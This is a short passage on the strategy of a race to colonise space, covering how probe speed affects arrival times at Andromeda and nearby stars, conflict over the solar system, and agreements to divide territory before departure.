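While probes can still be made faster, an early start matters less for distant galaxies than for nearby stars. A probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed would reach Andromeda about 250,000 years sooner than one travelling at 90 per cent, so it could leave 200,000 years later and still arrive first. Rivals would do better to improve their probes than to hurry, and would have time to negotiate. For a star 4 light years away, the faster probe gains only about five months. Once both sides have the fastest possible probes, even a short head start can decide who arrives first.

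The race would therefore be most urgent in the solar system and around the nearest stars, where defence is also weakest. There, one side could attack the other's launch sites, or take so much of the Sun's energy that the other had little left for its own probes.

Rivals could avoid this by agreeing to divide the territory before anybody left. Such an agreement would be unusually easy to keep between distant galaxies, because each side's defences would protect its share even if the other stopped honouring the deal. The difficult period would be just before departure, when either side could gain by secretly launching early. Inspectors would have to watch the whole solar system for launches, a much smaller task than policing a galaxy.
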